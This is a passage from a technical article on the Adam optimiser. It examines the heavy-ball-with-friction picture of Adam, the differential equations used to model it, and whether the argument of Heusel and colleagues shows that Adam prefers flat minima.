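# Adam as a heavy ball with friction: its second-order dynamics and whether it prefers flat minima

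## Adam, curvature and differential equations: the background

Adam is an algorithm for training neural networks. Training means adjusting a network's parameters, the many numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower the loss L(θ), which measures how badly the network with parameter vector θ fits its training examples. Adam works from the gradient g, the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the algorithm under a name short for "adaptive moment estimation". Together with its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, it is now the standard choice for training language models. The usual point of comparison is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a step against the gradient computed on a random batch of examples, with one learning rate η for all coordinates:

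θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

A large network has many parameter settings with almost the same low loss, and Adam and SGD may end at different ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, argued that Adam moves over the loss surface like a heavy ball with friction and therefore prefers flat minima, where the loss rises only slowly in every direction. Whether this is right depends on what Adam computes, how we measure flatness, and whether a differential equation can adequately approximate an algorithm that moves in discrete steps.

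### The update rule

At step t, Adam computes the gradient gₜ and then does five lines of arithmetic separately for each coordinate. Both m and v start at zero.

1. mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ
2. vₜ = β2 vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) gₜ²
3. m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ)
4. v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)
5. θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Line 1 keeps a running average of the gradient. The weight of an old gradient shrinks by the factor β1 at each step, so the default β1 = 0.9 gives a memory of roughly ten steps. Line 2 does the same for the squared gradient, where the default β2 = 0.999 gives a memory of roughly a thousand steps. These defaults come from a grid search by Kingma and Ba, as Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) note in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*. Libraries such as PyTorch still use them, but developers of large models often lower β2 to 0.95, which shortens the memory for squared gradients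 to about twenty steps.

Lines 3 and 4 are the bias correction. Because v starts at zero, its early values are too small. If the average squared gradient is constant, the expected value of vₜ is (1 − β2ᵗ) times that average, or one thousandth of it at the first step. Dividing vₜ by (1 − β2ᵗ) removes the error. The correction factor for m is within one per cent of 1 after 44 steps, and the factor for v after about 4,600, so many theoretical treatments leave both out.

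The constant ε in line 5, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. The denominator, which is P = √v + ε once the bias correction has faded, is the preconditioner. It gives each parameter its own effective learning rate, η/P. If a coordinate's gradient keeps its sign and size, m̂ and √v̂ are nearly equal in size and the parameter moves by about η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the step shrinks because the positive and negative terms in m̂ cancel while the squares in v̂ do not. Kingma and Ba bound the step at η(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), or 3.16η with the default β1 and β2. A coordinate reaches that bound only when its gradient has been zero at every earlier step.

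In a one-dimensional example, Adam minimizes L(θ) = ½θ², whose gradient is θ, starting at θ = 1 with the default memories and a negligible ε. The learning rate is 0.1, far above the usual 0.001, so that the movement is visible.

| Step | g | m | v | m̂ | √v̂ | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.1000 | 0.001000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9000 |
| 2 | 0.9000 | 0.1800 | 0.001809 | 0.9474 | 0.9513 | 0.8004 |
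| 3 | 0.8004 | 0.2420 | 0.002448 | 0.8931 | 0.9038 | 0.7016 |

Adam moves by 0.1000, 0.0996 and 0.0988, almost the full learning rate each time. Plain gradient descent with the same η goes to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, because its steps shrink with the slope. Multiplying the loss by 100 also multiplies every gradient, m̂ and √v̂ by 100, so Adam's three steps stay the same. Gradient descent instead goes to −9, then 81, then −729. Without bias correction, Adam's first step with either loss would be 3.16 times as long and would land at 0.684.

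### RMSProp and momentum as special cases

Setting β1 = 0 makes m equal to the current gradient, and what remains is RMSProp, as Fong and Yang (2026) note in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

The match is exact except for bias correction. RMSProp comes from a lecture course by Geoffrey Hinton. The slides, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky's *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, describe a running average of the squared gradient with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and no bias correction. This average has a short memory, so omitting the correction does little harm. With β2 = 0.999, the omission would make the first RMSProp step almost 32 times the learning rate.

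In another special case, the preconditioner P equals the same number c in every coordinate at every step, and line 5 becomes θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (η/c) mₜ. This is SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients instead of the current gradient. (Many texts write the average without the factor 1 − β1, which only rescales the learning rate.) The ball picture describes this algorithm. In the same lecture slides, the gradient changes the ball's velocity instead of its position, so the ball keeps going in its previous direction, and on a tilted plane it settles to a terminal velocity.

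Suppose instead that P is constant over time but differs between coordinates. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) call this "frozen Adam" in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. It is equivalent to SGD with momentum in the rescaled coordinates φ = P^(1/2) θ, where the update has no preconditioner. Adam itself differs because v, and therefore the rescaling, keeps changing during training.

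### Curvature, and its dependence on units

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the sharpness is the largest of them. Near a minimum, moving a distance r in the most curved direction raises the loss by about ½ × sharpness × r². A flat minimum is one with low sharpness.

For Adam, the preconditioned sharpness also matters. It is the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), which equals the ordinary sharpness in the stretched coordinates φ. Because P is computed from recent gradients, the preconditioned sharpness depends on the path Adam took as well as on its current parameters.

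How much the choice of coordinates matters is visible in a network with two weights. Let the network multiply its input by a and then by b, and train it to return 1 for the input 1, with loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss. On that curve the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entry 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it. The larger eigenvalue, the sharpness, is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½), so the first minimum looks flatter.

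Writing a = 3a′ changes the units of the first weight. The loss becomes ½(3a′b − 1)², and the sharpness on the curve becomes a² + 9b². The minimum that was at (1, 1) now has sharpness 10, and the one that was at (2, ½) has 6.25, so their order has reversed even though the network computes the same function at each minimum as before. A preconditioner with entries 1/9 for a and 1 for b gives the original network these same values of preconditioned sharpness at the two points, without any change of units.

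A claim that Adam prefers flat minima is incomplete unless it specifies the measure of flatness. Two papers can reach different conclusions about Adam because one uses the raw Hessian and the other uses the rescaled one.

### From small steps to a differential equation

Gradient descent on the full training data has no randomness, and its update rearranges to

(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)/η = −∇L(θₜ)

If η counts as a short interval of time, the left side is approximately a velocity. In the limit of small steps the iteration becomes gradient flow,

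dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

with k steps of the algorithm corresponding to time kη. The attraction is that calculus applies to a smooth curve far more easily than to a long chain of updates. Momentum adds an acceleration term and turns the equation into one of second order.

For the quadratic L = ½Sθ², where S is the curvature, gradient flow from θ = 1 follows e^(−St), while gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by (1 − ηS) at each step. With S = 1, the flow reaches 0.368 at time 1. Gradient descent reaches 0.349 after ten steps of size 0.1 and 0.366 after a hundred steps of size 0.01, so it matches the flow more closely as the steps shrink.

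The approximation also breaks down abruptly once S exceeds 2/η. The multiplier then falls below −1, so θ changes sign and grows at every step, as in the run to −729 above, while the flow still converges to zero. Neural networks usually reach this regime because sharpness tends to rise during training. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe full-batch gradient descent as following gradient flow closely while the sharpness is below 2/η and taking a different path once it reaches that threshold. The parameters then oscillate and the sharpness hovers around the threshold, a regime called the edge of stability. Adam has one too. In *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Regis and Chewi (2026) observe that earlier continuous-time models of Adam either take a limit in which oscillations vanish by construction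 or do not extend to the regime where they occur.

Batches bring in randomness. The gradient on a batch equals the full-data gradient plus gradient noise, an error with average zero and covariance matrix Σ. If the batch holds B examples drawn with replacement, Σ is the covariance of the single-example gradients divided by B, so larger batches are less noisy. In one unit of time SGD takes 1/η steps, and each adds noise of covariance η²Σ to the parameters. The total is ηΣ, and this fixes the size of the random term in the stochastic differential equation for SGD:

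dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η Σ^(1/2) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time. On the quadratic, the parameter now keeps fluctuating around the minimum instead of settling there. Its variance is close to ηΣ/(2S), so it increases with the learning rate η and decreases with the curvature S.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that, over a fixed stretch of time and for a sufficiently well-behaved loss and noise, averages over many runs of SGD differ from averages over solutions of the equation by at most a constant times η. A single run may still look nothing like a given solution. The equation also yields the practical rule that η should double when the batch size doubles, because doubling the batch size halves Σ and doubling η restores the random term. When noise dominates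 the gradient in Adam, dividing by √v makes every step about η long whatever the noise level, so in the equation that Malladi and colleagues derive for Adam, k steps correspond to time kη² instead of kη.

Adding noise to gradient flow does not correct its failure at the edge of stability. When the batch is the full data set, Σ is zero and the SGD equation reduces to gradient flow.

### Equal training loss, different solutions

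Models with equally low training loss can behave differently on new inputs. If we fit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the single example x = (1, 1) with target 1, any weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly, but the prediction on the new input (1, 0) is w₁, which can be anything. Large networks have the same freedom in far more dimensions, and theorists often assume that their best solutions form a minimiser manifold, a connected surface like the curve ab = 1. Every point on that surface fits the training data equally well, so the training procedure determines which one is reached. An optimiser's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is its implicit bias. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, recommend choosing optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. Interest in Adam's bias comes from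 the conjecture that flat minima generalise better, that is, do better on data not used in training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that among language models with equal training loss, the flatter ones did better on later tasks, though the dependence of flatness on units, shown above, is a standing objection to any simple version of the idea.

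### The question in dispute

There are several accounts of whether Adam prefers flat minima and why. Heusel and colleagues attribute the preference to inertia, with the average of past gradients acting as a velocity that carries Adam over small, narrow minima until it settles in a wide one. In another line of work, which Cattaneo and Shigida review, gradient noise knocks an optimiser out of sharp minima, and the prediction is that SGD escapes them sooner than Adam does. Cattaneo and Shigida themselves study the optimiser's memory, and calculate that old gradients in Adam's two averages act like an extra term in the loss that can favour or oppose flatness, depending on β1, β2 and the batch size. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, study the period after the training loss is already low, when noise makes Adam drift slowly along the minimiser manifold towards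 points that are flat by a measure specific to Adam. The last account, for which Cohen and colleagues (2022) supplied the main experiments, is based on stability. In this account, the learning rate η caps the preconditioned sharpness, at 38/η when β1 = 0.9, while the raw sharpness can keep rising.

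## The claim that Adam rolls like a heavy ball into flat minima

Heusel and colleagues described Adam as a heavy ball while working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are hard to train. A GAN has two networks, a generator that turns random numbers into samples, usually images, and a discriminator that learns to tell these samples from real ones. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, so each network's loss depends on the other's parameters. Training may cycle instead of converging, or it may end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. For example, a generator trained on photographs of thousands of people might produce only small variations on a handful of faces.

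They mainly proposed giving the two networks separate learning rates, the "two time-scale update rule" of the paper's title. For SGD, they proved under a list of assumptions that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of settings at which neither network can lower its own loss by a small change. But they wanted to train with Adam, and such a proof requires a differential equation that the algorithm follows in the limit of small steps, so they chose the equation for a heavy ball with friction.

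They also applied it to mode collapse, arguing that a generator with velocity is harder to push into a small region. On their account, mode collapse corresponds to small local minima, which the ball typically overshoots and may leave for a flat one.

### From faster convergence to the exploration of minima

For a ball of unit mass, the equation is

θ″ + cθ′ + ∇L(θ) = 0

where θ′ is the velocity, θ″ the acceleration and c the friction. The loss is the ball's potential energy, so the slope pushes the ball downhill while friction opposes its motion. Attouch and Fadili, in *From the Ravine Method to the Nesterov Method and Vice Versa*, trace the method to Boris Polyak in 1964. They also quote a view that Polyak took inspiration from Gelfand and Tsetlin's ravine method of 1961, which imitates water running down steep gullies and then along the main valley.

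Polyak was after speed. The usual iterative methods, Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, observed, compute each point from the previous one alone and often converge very slowly, whereas a method that remembers several earlier points can be much faster for little extra work. The discrete heavy ball remembers two:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇L(θₖ) + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

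Danilova, Kulakova and Polyak (2018), in *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method*, restate how much faster the heavy ball converges than plain gradient descent on a quadratic bowl. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With the best α and β, each step eventually multiplies the error by a factor close to (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), while the best factor for gradient descent is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For κ = 10,000 these are 0.980 and 0.9998, so the heavy ball makes as much progress in about 50 steps as gradient descent does in about 5,000.

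Polyak derived convergence rates for strongly convex functions, as Kassing and Weissmann (2024) point out in *Polyak's Heavy Ball Method Achieves Accelerated Local Rate of Convergence*. These functions, which include quadratic bowls, have only one minimum, so the ball has no flatter minimum to reach and overshooting is only a disadvantage. Danilova and colleagues prove that, at the fastest settings and with κ = 10,000, the distance from the minimum can grow to 18 times its initial value before it shrinks, even when the ball starts from rest.

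Attouch, Goudou and Redont (2000) later studied surfaces with many minima in *The Heavy Ball with Friction Method, I. The Continuous Dynamical System*. They proved that the ball converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, for several classes of function. For one class, the Morse functions, whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at any critical point, the limit is generically a local minimum. They also constructed a surface on which the ball never settles. They used the method to find different local minima of the same function by following the ball's trajectories. Apidopoulos, Ginatta and Villa (2022), in *Convergence rates for the heavy-ball continuous dynamics for non-convex optimization*, explain that this is possible because the ball, unlike gradient flow, can travel uphill, so a well-chosen initial velocity takes it out of a local minimum. Exploring a function this way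 produces a list of minima to compare, whether or not the ball favours flat ones.

The idea that inertia helps an optimiser escape poor minima is still common. Nouy and Somacal (2026), in *Natural gradient descent with momentum*, give it as a reason for adding momentum to another optimiser, which would otherwise stop in the first local minimum it met. Distill's *Why Momentum Really Works* calls the ball rolling through narrow valleys and local minima a "popular story" that isn't wrong but doesn't explain much of what momentum does.

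The heavy-ball equation also only approximates the motion of an object on the loss surface under gravity. *Heavy sphere, method of the*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives an equation for a point sliding on the surface in which the gradient is divided by 1 + |∇L|². The usual heavy-ball equation omits this divisor, which is close to 1 near a critical point. On a slope of 3 the divisor is 10, so the usual equation pushes the ball ten times as hard. The picture of a marble on a hilly curve is therefore least accurate where the slope is steep.

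### The energy that friction drains

The main tool for studying the equation is the ball's total energy, potential plus kinetic:

E = L(θ) + ½|θ′|²

Differentiating gives E′ = ∇L·θ′ + θ′·θ″. The equation of motion lets us replace θ″ by −cθ′ − ∇L, the two gradient terms cancel, and

E′ = −c|θ′|²

The energy falls whenever the ball moves. If the ball starts from rest, its initial energy equals its loss, so the loss can never rise above its starting value, as Apidopoulos and colleagues note. The ball can climb out of a dip only with energy it brought from higher ground.

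Curvature does not appear in the formula for E′. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show that when a ball swings in a quadratic bowl with little friction, its energy, averaged over many swings, decays like e^(−ct) whatever the curvature. The ball swings faster in a sharp bowl than in a flat one, but its energy decays at the same rate. If friction favours flat minima at all, it must do so while the ball is passing through and can still leave.

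The discrete method also has an energy, but the guarantee is narrower. Danilova and colleagues prove that a similar quantity never increases if α is below 1/S and β is at most √(1 − αS), where S is a bound on the curvature over the whole surface. Adam with a frozen preconditioner corresponds to α = η(1 − β1) and β = β1 in rescaled coordinates, so the condition becomes S ≤ (1 + β1)/η, or 1.9/η for β1 = 0.9. Such an Adam becomes unstable only at 38/η, which is twenty times higher, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm itself in most of its stable range.

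### Theorem 2 step by step

To connect Adam with the ball, Heusel and colleagues relied on Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2016), in *Stochastic Heavy ball*, who had studied a version of the method with noisy gradients:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − ηₙ₊₁ mₙ

mₙ₊₁ = mₙ + ηₙ₊₁ rₙ (∇L(θₙ) − mₙ + noise)

Here ηₙ is the learning rate at step n, and rₙ sets how quickly old gradients fade from the average m. The second line matches Adam's rule for m if β1 = 1 − ηₙ₊₁rₙ. (Adam steps along the newest average, while this scheme steps along the previous one, but the difference disappears as the steps shrink.) Theorem 2 of Heusel and colleagues extends the match to all of Adam in four stages.

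Gadat and colleagues let the learning rate fall as n^(−τ), with τ above 0 and at most 1. Their convergence result requires the sum of ηₙ₊₁rₙ to be infinite, so that the ball can travel as far as necessary, and the sum of ηₙ₊₁²rₙ to be finite, so that the noise eventually dies out. If r is constant, τ must be above ½. A constant learning rate does not meet both conditions.

**Memory settings that rise towards 1.** They tie β1 to the learning rate by the formula above and set β2 = 1 − αηₙ₊₁rₙ, where α is now a positive constant that fixes the ratio of the two memories. The defaults correspond to α = 0.01. If r is constant and training starts with η = 0.001 and β1 = 0.9, then r = 100. β1 must rise to 0.99 when η falls to 0.0001, and to 0.999 when η falls to 0.00001. The average then covers a thousand steps instead of ten. In ordinary training, β1 stays at 0.9.

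The derivation assumes that second moments are stationary, meaning that the average squared gradient of each coordinate does not change during training. Then vₙ fluctuates around a fixed value v, and Adam, which divides by √vₙ, divides on average by a constant.

**Normalisation as extra noise.** What remains is the fluctuation δ = vₙ − v. To first order,

1/√(v + δ) ≈ 1/√v − δ/(2v^(3/2))

The first term rescales the gradient by a constant. Because δ has mean zero, they treat the second as extra noise of a kind that Gadat and colleagues' scheme already allows. Adam is then a heavy ball with noise, so the heavy ball's convergence result applies to it too.

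The last step of the argument is not rigorous. The first-order formula is accurate for small fluctuations but gives a negative step size once vₙ exceeds 3v. Gadat and colleagues also require noise whose expected value is zero given everything that has happened so far, but with β2 = 0.999, each fluctuation in v carries over almost entirely to the next step, so it is largely predictable. The fluctuation also comes from the same gradients as m, which it multiplies. One can repair much of this within the theorem's assumptions, because as β2 rises towards 1, v averages over more steps, and δ should shrink towards zero if v's target is fixed.

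Stationarity is much harder to defend. Without batch noise, it contradicts convergence, because the gradient and its square both go to zero as Adam approaches a critical point. Batch noise can keep the average squared gradient above zero near a minimum, so the assumption may be reasonable there for a while. It is least plausible earlier in training, when gradients change in size and the ball is supposed to roll past sharp minima. If v varies, the preconditioner changes along the path, and describing Adam requires another equation for v.

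### Checking the constants

Even with everything granted, the equation in Theorem 2 needs care. Write the learning rate as a short interval of time, as for gradient flow, and take v to be constant. A constant preconditioner disappears in the coordinates φ = P^(1/2)θ, so we can set it to 1. The two update lines become

θ′ = −m

m′ = r(∇L − m)

Differentiating the first line gives θ″ = −m′ = −r∇L + rm, and since m = −θ′,

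θ″ + rθ′ + r∇L = 0

The same r multiplies the friction and the slope. In these units the ball's energy is L + |m|²/(2r), which falls at the rate |m|². Heusel and colleagues print a different equation,

θ″ + a(t)θ′ + ∇L = 0

where a is also their symbol for the learning rate.

A change of clock accounts for the missing r in front of the gradient. Let s = √r t for constant r. Each derivative with respect to t then equals √r times a derivative with respect to s, so the equation becomes

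r θ_ss + r^(3/2) θ_s + r∇L = 0

with subscripts for derivatives in s. Dividing by r leaves a unit-mass heavy ball with friction √r. The path is the same and only the timing differs. Such rescalings are standard; Attouch, Boţ and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Nesterov Accelerated Dynamics from Heavy Ball Dynamics via Time Rescaling*, use one to pass from the heavy ball to a well-known relative, Nesterov's accelerated method.

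The friction agrees with the journal version, *Stochastic heavy ball* (Gadat, Panloup and Saadane, 2018), which gives √λ for a memory that fades exponentially at rate λ. The paper also treats a memory that lengthens with time, r(t) = r/t. For that memory, the same calculation with the clock s = 2√(rt) gives friction (2r − 1)/s, which also matches theirs. The 2016 preprint swaps the two functions that define the exponential memory, and the pair as printed would give λ^(3/2) instead of √λ. The appendix to Heusel and colleagues' paper repeats the swapped pair.

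The remaining question is what a(t) stands for. If it is a general friction coefficient, the printed equation is correct after the change of clock. If it is the learning rate, as the notation suggests, the equation is wrong, because friction would fade to zero during training, whereas for constant r it stays at √r. The mix-up probably arose because Gadat and colleagues use γ for both the friction and the step size.

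With η = 0.001 and β1 = 0.9, r is 100 and the friction is 10, whereas taking the learning rate as the friction would give 0.001. On level ground, a ball with speed u and friction c coasts a distance u/c before it stops. A ball with friction 0.001 would therefore coast ten thousand times as far as one with friction 10, and would seem far better at leaving minima than Adam is.

### Which dips catch the ball

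The intuition behind the flatness claim is sound in at least one simple case. A ball of unit mass moves at speed u across a level stretch of loss and comes to a dip of width w and depth D. The dip has a level floor and walls so steep that friction has no effect while the ball is on them.

On the way in, the ball converts the drop D into kinetic energy, and its speed rises to √(u² + 2D). On the floor only friction acts. It takes away speed in proportion to the distance covered, so the ball reaches the far wall with speed √(u² + 2D) − cw. To climb out it needs at least √(2D). The dip therefore catches the ball if

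√(u² + 2D) − √(2D) < cw

The left side is the speed that the ball can lose and still climb out of the dip, and the right side is the speed that it would lose in crossing the floor. With u = 1, D = 0.5 and c = 0.5, it can lose 0.414. In a dip of width 0.5, it loses 0.25 and rolls out on the other side. In a dip of width 1, it loses 0.5, so it reaches the far wall at a speed of 0.914. It needs a speed of 1 to climb out, so it bounces between the walls until it stops. In this example, the ball does pass over a narrow minimum and settle in a wide one of equal depth. Gradient flow has no velocity to carry it up a wall, so it would stay in whichever dip it entered first.

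Depth also matters. A deeper dip makes the ball faster on the floor but raises the speed needed to leave, and the margin between the two shrinks. In the last two rows of the table, with the same u and c, the preference for width reverses.

| Width w | Depth D | Speed it can afford to lose | Speed it would lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.25 | rolls through |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.5 | stays |
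| 0.5 | 2 | 0.236 | 0.25 | stays |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.648 | 0.5 | rolls through |

The ball crosses a wide, shallow dip and stops in one that is half as wide and twenty times as deep. This may help training, since the deeper minimum has the lower loss. But it means the heavy-ball picture does not fully explain a preference for flat minima, because the ball tends to stop in dips that take away enough of its energy, and width is only one way a dip can do that. When the competing minima are about equally deep, the ball tends to stop in the wider one.

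The same formula gives the size of the minima that Adam could pass over in this way. Suppose that the gradient in one coordinate has kept its sign and size for a while, so that Adam moves by about η per step. This is a speed of 1 in time measured by the learning rate and 1/√r on the rescaled clock, where the friction is √r. The left side of the capture condition is never greater than u, so any dip wider than u/c catches the ball, however shallow it is. Here

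u/c = 1/r = η/(1 − β1)

or 0.01 with η = 0.001 and β1 = 0.9. The update rule gives nearly the same figure directly: if the gradient vanished, the remaining steps would be 0.9η, 0.81η and so on, which add up to 9η. Inertia alone can therefore take Adam across minima up to about ten learning rates wide in that coordinate, and fewer of them if they are deep. In ordinary training the learning rate usually falls while β1 stays fixed, and this reach shrinks in proportion. Under the schedule of Theorem 2 it would stay at 0.01.

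### The proof and the drawing

Heusel and colleagues prove a result about convergence under the assumptions above, and none of the theorems behind it compares one minimum with another. Gadat and colleagues' first theorem shows that the noisy ball converges with probability one to a critical point if the loss is smooth, grows in every direction but no faster than a quadratic, and has suitably isolated critical points. Their second theorem also assumes that the noise pushes in every direction, which dislodges the ball from saddle points and maxima, so it converges to a local minimum. That minimum may be sharp, because a ball that enters a sharp minimum slowly enough will stay there.

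To prove that the ball prefers flat minima, one would have to compare how often it ends in flat and sharp minima from a realistic range of starting points. Gadat and colleagues name a related property, the heavy ball's ability to escape local traps, as an original motivation for their work, but describe the question of its value on surfaces with several wells as "very difficult to tackle in full generality".

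To support the claim that Adam prefers flat minima, Heusel and colleagues include a drawing of a ball that overshoots one local minimum and settles in a flatter one. The drawing illustrates a possible path, much like the second row of the table. They also cite Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997) for the idea that flat minima generalise well, but this does not establish that Adam finds them.

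The step from flatness to mode collapse has a difficulty of its own. A collapsed generator covers a small region in the space of images, while a sharp minimum is a small region in the space of parameters. It is not obvious that the two go together, since a generator could return the same few faces over a wide range of parameter settings. The ball picture also presupposes a surface that stays still. As the discriminator learns, the generator's loss changes even at fixed parameters, and the energy equation acquires an extra term:

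E′ = −c|θ′|² + ∂L/∂t

The moving surface can thus return energy that friction has removed. Separate learning rates help somewhat, because if one network adapts much faster than the other, the slower one trains against a network that has nearly finished adjusting to it.

Heusel and colleagues tested the two learning rates on image and text generation. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which they introduced in the same paper. It passes real and generated images through a trained image classifier and compares the mean and covariance of the resulting features. A lower distance means a closer match. For a type of GAN called WGAN-GP, separate learning rates reduced the distance from 29.3 to 24.8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and from 20.5 to 9.5 on pictures of bedrooms. For text, they compared how often short strings of characters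 occurred in real and generated samples.

Because the image measure includes the covariance of the features, it is sensitive to mode collapse, and lower values may partly reflect more varied samples. But the experiments compared training with two learning rates to training with one. A test of the heavy-ball claim would have to vary the inertia, for example by changing β1 with everything else fixed. Many later GANs trained well with β1 = 0, which removes the inertia altogether. The experiments also did not measure the sharpness of the minima that Adam reached.

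## Which differential equation describes Adam as it is run?

Theorem 2 treats v as constant. When v instead follows its own differential equation, Adam's dynamics are still those of a ball with friction, but the ball's mass and friction change as it moves.

### Three coupled equations

Adam's rule for m rearranges to

mₜ − mₜ₋₁ = (1 − β1)(gₜ − mₜ₋₁)

Treat η as a short interval of time, as for gradient flow, and divide both sides by it. The left side becomes a rate of change, and the right side acquires the factor a = (1 − β1)/η. The rule for v works in the same way, with b = (1 − β2)/η. If a and b stay fixed while η shrinks, Adam without bias correction turns into

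θ′ = −m/P

m′ = a(g − m)

v′ = b(g² − v)

where P = √v + ε and every coordinate has its own copy of the three equations. With batch noise, g in the second equation stands for the full-data gradient ∇L, because m averages over more and more steps as η shrinks and the noise cancels. Squares do not cancel, so g² in the third equation stands for the average squared gradient, which is (∇L)² plus the variance of the noise.

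For η = 0.001 and the default memories, a is 100 and b is 1. One unit of time is a thousand steps, and m adjusts in about 0.01 units and v in about one unit.

Two papers derived these equations within a few weeks of each other. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Barakat and Bianchi, 2018) includes noise and bias correction, and proves that over any fixed time interval Adam's path converges in probability to the solution as η goes to zero. *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (Belotto da Silva and Gazeau, 2018) leaves out the noise but covers a wider family, which includes the heavy ball when v is constant. It bounds the error by a constant times η, but the constant depends on the length of the interval, so the bound may be of little use late in a long run.

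Gould and Tanaka (2024) also provide some direct evidence in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*. They solved a closely related equation numerically and compared the solution with the discrete paths of 16 randomly chosen transformer parameters. The two agreed closely at a learning rate of 0.001.

### A ball whose mass changes

The first equation gives m = −Pθ′, and therefore m′ = −Pθ″ − P′θ′. Substituting both into the second equation and dividing by a leaves

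(P/a)θ″ + (P + P′/a)θ′ + ∇L = 0

This equation describes each coordinate as a ball with its own mass, P/a, and friction, P + P′/a. A coordinate with a history of large gradients has more mass and more friction. If P is constant, the equation reduces to the one Theorem 2 is based on.

The term P′/a comes from the change in mass. A cart rolling through rain slows down even without brakes, because the water that falls in has no forward speed. Similarly, for the same m, the ball slows down as it gains mass when v rises and speeds up as it loses mass when v falls.

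The friction can fall only slightly below P, but it has no upper limit. Even when the gradient is zero, v falls only at the rate b and √v at half that rate, so the friction is never below P(1 − b/(2a)), which is 0.995P at the default settings. At the same settings, a single gradient 100 times as large as √v multiplies v by eleven in one step, and P by more than three.

### When the energy falls

The total energy is again the loss plus the kinetic energy, now with a different mass in each coordinate:

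E = L(θ) + ½ Σ (P/a)θ′²

Since θ′ = −m/P, the kinetic part equals Σ m²/(2aP). It changes at the rate

Σ [m(∇L − m)/P − m²P′/(2aP²)]

while the loss changes at the rate −Σ m∇L/P. The terms in ∇L cancel, and writing m as −Pθ′ gives

E′ = −Σ (P + P′/(2a)) θ′²

The energy could rise only if P fell fast enough to make the bracket negative. But P′ is at least −bP/2, for the reason just given, so

E′ ≤ −(1 − b/(4a)) Σ Pθ′²

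and the energy cannot rise when b is at most 4a. Barakat and Bianchi assume exactly this. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau write the condition as 3 + β2 > 4β1, which is the same apart from the boundary case. With β1 = 0.9 it allows any β2 above 0.6. With β1 = 0.99 it requires β2 above 0.96, which rules out the popular 0.95.

We can see where the 4 comes from by considering a ball on level ground, where the gradient is zero. If ε is negligible, m decays like e^(−at) and √v like e^(−bt/2). The kinetic energy is proportional to m²/√v, so it grows if b exceeds 4a. The speed, |m|/√v, grows if b exceeds 2a. When b is between 2a and 4a, the ball speeds up while losing energy because its mass is shrinking.

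In practice the lower threshold seems to matter more. *From Adam to Adam-like Lagrangians* (Heredia, 2026) requires β1 ≤ √β2. This is the discrete version of b ≤ 2a, because when the gradient is zero, each Adam step is β1/√β2 times the previous one. Gould and Tanaka derive nearly the same boundary as a condition for bounded updates. When they trained a 30-million-parameter transformer, the updates began to grow exponentially almost as soon as the settings crossed that boundary, at close to the predicted rate. The default settings are well inside both limits.

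Bias correction changes only the start of the motion. In the energy that Barakat and Bianchi use, the ball starts with no mass and gains it over the first few dozen steps. Its initial speed is about 1 if the noise is small. They conclude that the loss never exceeds its starting value and credit bias correction for this. The same bound holds for the uncorrected equations if m starts at zero, as it does in Adam, because the ball then starts from rest.

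### Other limits give other equations

A real run of Adam has one learning rate η and one pair of memory lengths, set by β₁ and β₂, and nothing in it shrinks to zero. A differential equation derived in the limit η → 0 is useful if it keeps the effects that matter at the run's actual values. Whether it does depends on what else changes along with η.

The simplest choice leaves β1 and β2 alone. Then a and b grow without bound, the mass P/a goes to zero, and a first-order equation remains. This is roughly what happens in ordinary training when η falls on a schedule and the memories stay put. Kovachki and Stuart (2019), in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, proved the result for momentum without a preconditioner. The method follows gradient flow with an error proportional to the learning rate, apart from a constant change of speed. They also proved the same error bound for an equation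 with a small mass, which for P = 1 and in the time units used here is

η(1 + β1)/(2(1 − β1))

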